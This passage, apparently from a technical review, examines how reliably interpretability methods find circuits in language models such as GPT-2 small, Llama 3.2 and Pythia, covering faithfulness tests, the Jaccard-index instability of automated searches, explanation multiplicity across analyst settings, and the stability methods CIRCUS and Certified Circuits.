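None of those tests checks the three-step explanation itself. One way to test it is to find prompts on which the proposed algorithm should fail and see whether the model fails too. Wang and colleagues split the prompt in two and inserted a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day". Both names then appear twice, so an algorithm that discards repeated names has nothing left to output.

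GPT-2 small preferred "John" on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. The explanation had correctly predicted this type of error, but it doesn't account for the model still preferring "Mary" about 77% of the time. Either some other process favours "Mary", or the model detects repeated names in a less all-or-nothing way than the three steps suggest.

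*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) later ran the circuit alone on prompts of this kind. The circuit did significantly better than the full model, which is a failure of faithfulness because a faithful circuit should match the model's performance. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8) divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". Isolating the circuit cuts that head's routes from every token except the second "John". The head therefore attends mainly to "John", which steers the name movers away from that name.

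The isolated circuit gets these prompts right because the researchers specified the position of the wrong name. They defined the circuit on sentences in which only the subject appears twice, so it cannot detect that "Mary" is also repeated. Most of its heads kept similar attention patterns on the new prompts, so the individual components generalised fairly well. But the circuit as a whole did not behave like the model, and a researcher who measured only accuracy would have concluded that it generalised.

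### Repeating the search with other prompts

Wang and colleagues identified their circuit by hand, but most researchers now use automated methods. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) examined how much these methods' results change when the prompts or settings change. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one trained to follow instructions. The three tasks were the indirect-object task, matching a verb to a singular or plural subject, and choosing a later year (after "the war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", the model should continue with a number above 73).

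The automated methods begin by scoring every connection in the model. The score of connection e on one prompt is

S(e) = Y(e corrupted) − Y(normal run)

where Y is a measure of the model's performance, such as the lead of "Mary" over "John". Researchers corrupt a connection by patching in its signal from an altered prompt. They average each connection's score over many prompts and keep the strongest connections. Exact scores take too long to compute in large models, so researchers usually estimate them by multiplying the change in the signal by the gradient of Y.

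Exact scores in GPT-2 small varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. For the simplest gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging removes much of this variation. Over 100 prompts, a score whose standard deviation equals its mean has a standard error of only 10% of the mean. But when many connections score near the cutoff, an error of that size can change which ones are included in the circuit.

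To compare two circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections that appear in both by the number that appear in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For the later-year task, for example, one combination of settings produced a circuit of 28 connections in the instruction-trained Llama, and another produced a circuit of ten. The reported index of 0.086 means that the circuits shared three connections, since 3 / (28 + 10 − 3) = 0.086. Even if all ten had been among the 28, the index would have been only 0.36, so differences in size lower it as well as differences in content. The two circuits were almost equally faithful, giving a different answer from the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts.

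The main experiment used bootstrap resampling. The researchers drew 100 new sets of prompts from each original set, keeping the size the same and allowing repeated prompts, and searched for a circuit with each new set. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
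|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of J share 2J / (1 + J) of their connections, so an index of 0.561 means they share about 72%. The Llama circuits were less stable than those in GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting a circuit as stable only if its mean index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, or about 89% shared connections for circuits of equal size. They describe this threshold as tentative, and the results give no specific reason to choose 0.8.

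They take the higher figures for new datasets and paraphrases as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual connections. That conclusion is doubtful. An average should vary about as much between bootstrap resamples as between new datasets of the same size, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain why the resampled circuits were so much less alike. The paraphrasing result also leaves out the verb task, so it is hard to compare with the other two results.

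A more serious problem is that many of the circuits did not work. In the instruction-trained Llama, the circuits for the indirect-object task had between three and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The lowest index in that comparison, 0.071, corresponds to one shared connection out of 14. A search that fails to find a working circuit will probably give inconsistent results, so the inconsistency is weak evidence about whether a good circuit would replicate. The later-year circuits are better evidence of instability, because they matched the model about equally well but had little in common.

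Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability, since more data or better estimates might remove some of the variation. They show that the search often returns a different circuit, but this doesn't mean that the model lacks a single correct one.

### Two analysts with different settings

Researchers also have to choose the settings of the search, and they can reasonably choose differently. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how these choices affect the results for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Mahale combined published options for seven choices, such as how to corrupt the prompts and how to score the circuit, and fixed the main analysis in advance. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act.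 Each statement listed whether early, middle or late layers contributed most and whether the circuit was small or widely distributed.

Two different combinations of settings led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, described a distributed circuit mainly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, described a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Mahale calls these contradictory. Disagreement about which layers contain the circuit is a serious problem for a layer-by-layer account.

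But the two statements may describe different parts of the same sequence of steps, since each is only about the dominant part of the network. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found first detects the repeated name, then copies the answer in layers 9 and 10. A search that keeps only a few connections might retain mostly the copying step, while one that keeps more might add many connections from early layers.

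Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed in 27.46% of pairs, compared with 42.30% for random circuits of matching size. The search therefore finds something real about the model, though it still often gives conflicting descriptions. The rate of disagreement was almost the same (27.06%) when the statements mentioned only the layers. The circuits themselves overlapped very little, with a median Jaccard index of 0.04 across pairs.

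Mahale then checked whether the circuits at least behaved alike. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The circuits' kappa was 0.0146, because circuits with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would also have agreed on about 60% of prompts. Mahale concludes that the circuits were functionally uncorrelated, so they can't all be versions of one mechanism.

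The result is weaker than it sounds because many of the circuits barely did the task. About a third had only ten connections, and the lowest average accuracy was 51%, about what guessing between the two names would give. We would expect such circuits to make unrelated errors. The highest average accuracy was 95%, and at that level kappa depends on the few prompts where a circuit failed. Two circuits could use the same mechanism but fail on different prompts because they lacked different minor connections.

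The study covers one model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### Can different circuits express one mechanism?

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that circuits can look different while doing the same thing. In their copying task, the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then other words, then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". They divided the words into four groups by how common they were in Pythia's training text and added a mixed group. They searched for a circuit three times per group in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

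The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits for the same word group had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, and two circuits for different groups had 0.366. If the differences between groups reflected different mechanisms, the connections found only for rare words should mainly help with rare words. To test this, the researchers started with the connections common to all five groups, added those found only for one group, and measured the gain in accuracy:

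transfer = average gain on the other groups / gain on the group itself

A value of 1 means the added connections help all groups equally. The values ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest, so connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. Connections that appeared for at least three of the five groups were enough to recover 99% or more of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

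A stable mechanism can coexist with a low Jaccard index. Suppose that every search finds the same 60 essential connections and picks another 40 at random from 200 connections of almost equal value. Two such circuits would have 132 distinct connections between them and share about 68, an index of 0.52, even though the essential part replicated perfectly. Méloux and colleagues found a similar index, 0.561, with bootstrap resampling.

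Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a positive control. They trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used attention for copying and MLPs for recalling the table. In those six, circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct.

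Some of the other evidence is less convincing. In models above 70 million parameters, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. But the circuits for those models were 88% to 96% accurate on average, so they would have agreed about 79% to 92% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. On this measure, they may have been no more alike than Mahale's circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that exchanging states between word groups transferred the answer almost perfectly, but the exchange worked best in late layers, where a state largely determines the output regardless of how it was produced.

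The transfer results are still strong, and they held in a smaller study of verb agreement. They apply when the task and search method stay fixed and only the words change. Mahale changed the search method, so Mahale's results don't contradict them. The same search can return different versions of one mechanism, while searches with different settings return circuits that do different things, including some that hardly work.

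Some evidence suggests that models also reuse components across tasks. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares about 78% of its attention heads with a circuit for questions about coloured objects. Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed the indirect-object circuit through training in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the algorithm remained stable while the individual heads changed.

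This is encouraging for layerwise accounts, which usually depend more on the sequence of steps than on particular heads. But shared heads don't prove a shared computation, since Franco and colleagues (2026) found that a head can keep its general role in the indirect-object task while carrying different signals for different sentence templates.

### Keeping what survives

The best-supported finding is that repeated searches return different circuits. It is less clear whether circuits hold up on new inputs. The copying circuits transferred well, but the indirect-object circuit succeeded on the double-name prompts in a way the model did not. Researchers have tested explanations of how circuits work much less often. In the best-studied case, the three-step explanation seems broadly right but incomplete. The two main remedies deal with the unstable search by running it many times and keeping only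 what recurs.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies this idea to attribution graphs, whose nodes are features instead of attention heads. The method prunes one graph at several thresholds and gives each connection a stability score, the share of pruned versions in which it survives. Connections that survive in every version form the core, those that survive in at least half are possible alternatives, and the rest count as noise.

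If each version pruned more than the last, the core would be identical to the most heavily pruned version. Parekh therefore combined strict thresholds for features with loose thresholds for connections, and vice versa.

On short factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the core was about 40 times smaller than all the pruned versions combined. Parekh tested whether the core affects the answer by copying its features from a prompt with a different answer. Across 20 prompts, this moved the output toward the other answer by 19.4 points on average. Copying the same number of features with similar influence scores moved it by 1.6 points, and copying every feature that appeared in any version moved it by 34.2. The core therefore contains some, but not all, of the features that matter. Stability correlated only weakly (0.29) with the estimated effect of removing a connection.

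Every version in *CIRCUS* comes from the same graph, so a connection can appear in every version and still result from an error in that graph. The method also doesn't show whether another prompt would give the same core.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, vary the prompts instead. Their method deletes a random share of them, runs the search and repeats this 1,000 times. A connection enters the circuit if the search selects it in more than a proportion τ of runs, and it is certified as excluded if the search leaves it out that often. The method makes no decision about the others and omits them. Anani and colleagues prove that, with 99.9% confidence, each certified decision stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r prompts, where

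r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and p is the probability of deleting each prompt. With τ at 0.95, deleting 60% of the prompts gives r = 1, so the guarantee covers a single change. Covering 59 changes requires deleting 99% of the prompts in each run, which works only with a very large dataset.

In GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for the indirect-object task answered every test prompt correctly with 58% fewer connections than the ordinary search needed. But it still contained 12.9% of the model's connections, or about 4,200 if the model has 32,491, as Mahale counted. That is too many to explain one by one. On prompts from a different distribution, the best certified circuit contained 49% of all connections.

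The guarantee covers small changes to the prompts but not a different scoring method, a different way of corrupting prompts or a complete set of paraphrases. Mahale found that the choice of prompts made almost no difference to the final statements, while the choice of scoring method made the biggest difference. A certified circuit could therefore be stable under small prompt changes, which matter least to an auditor, and still change with the scoring method.

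Stability also can't show that an explanation is correct, since a search that always returned the same ten connections would be perfectly stable. Combining the two remedies, by keeping only connections that survive changes to both the prompts and the settings, would give a better candidate circuit. Researchers would then have to write down what the circuit should do on unfamiliar prompts, including ones where the proposed algorithm should fail, and compare those predictions with what the full model does.
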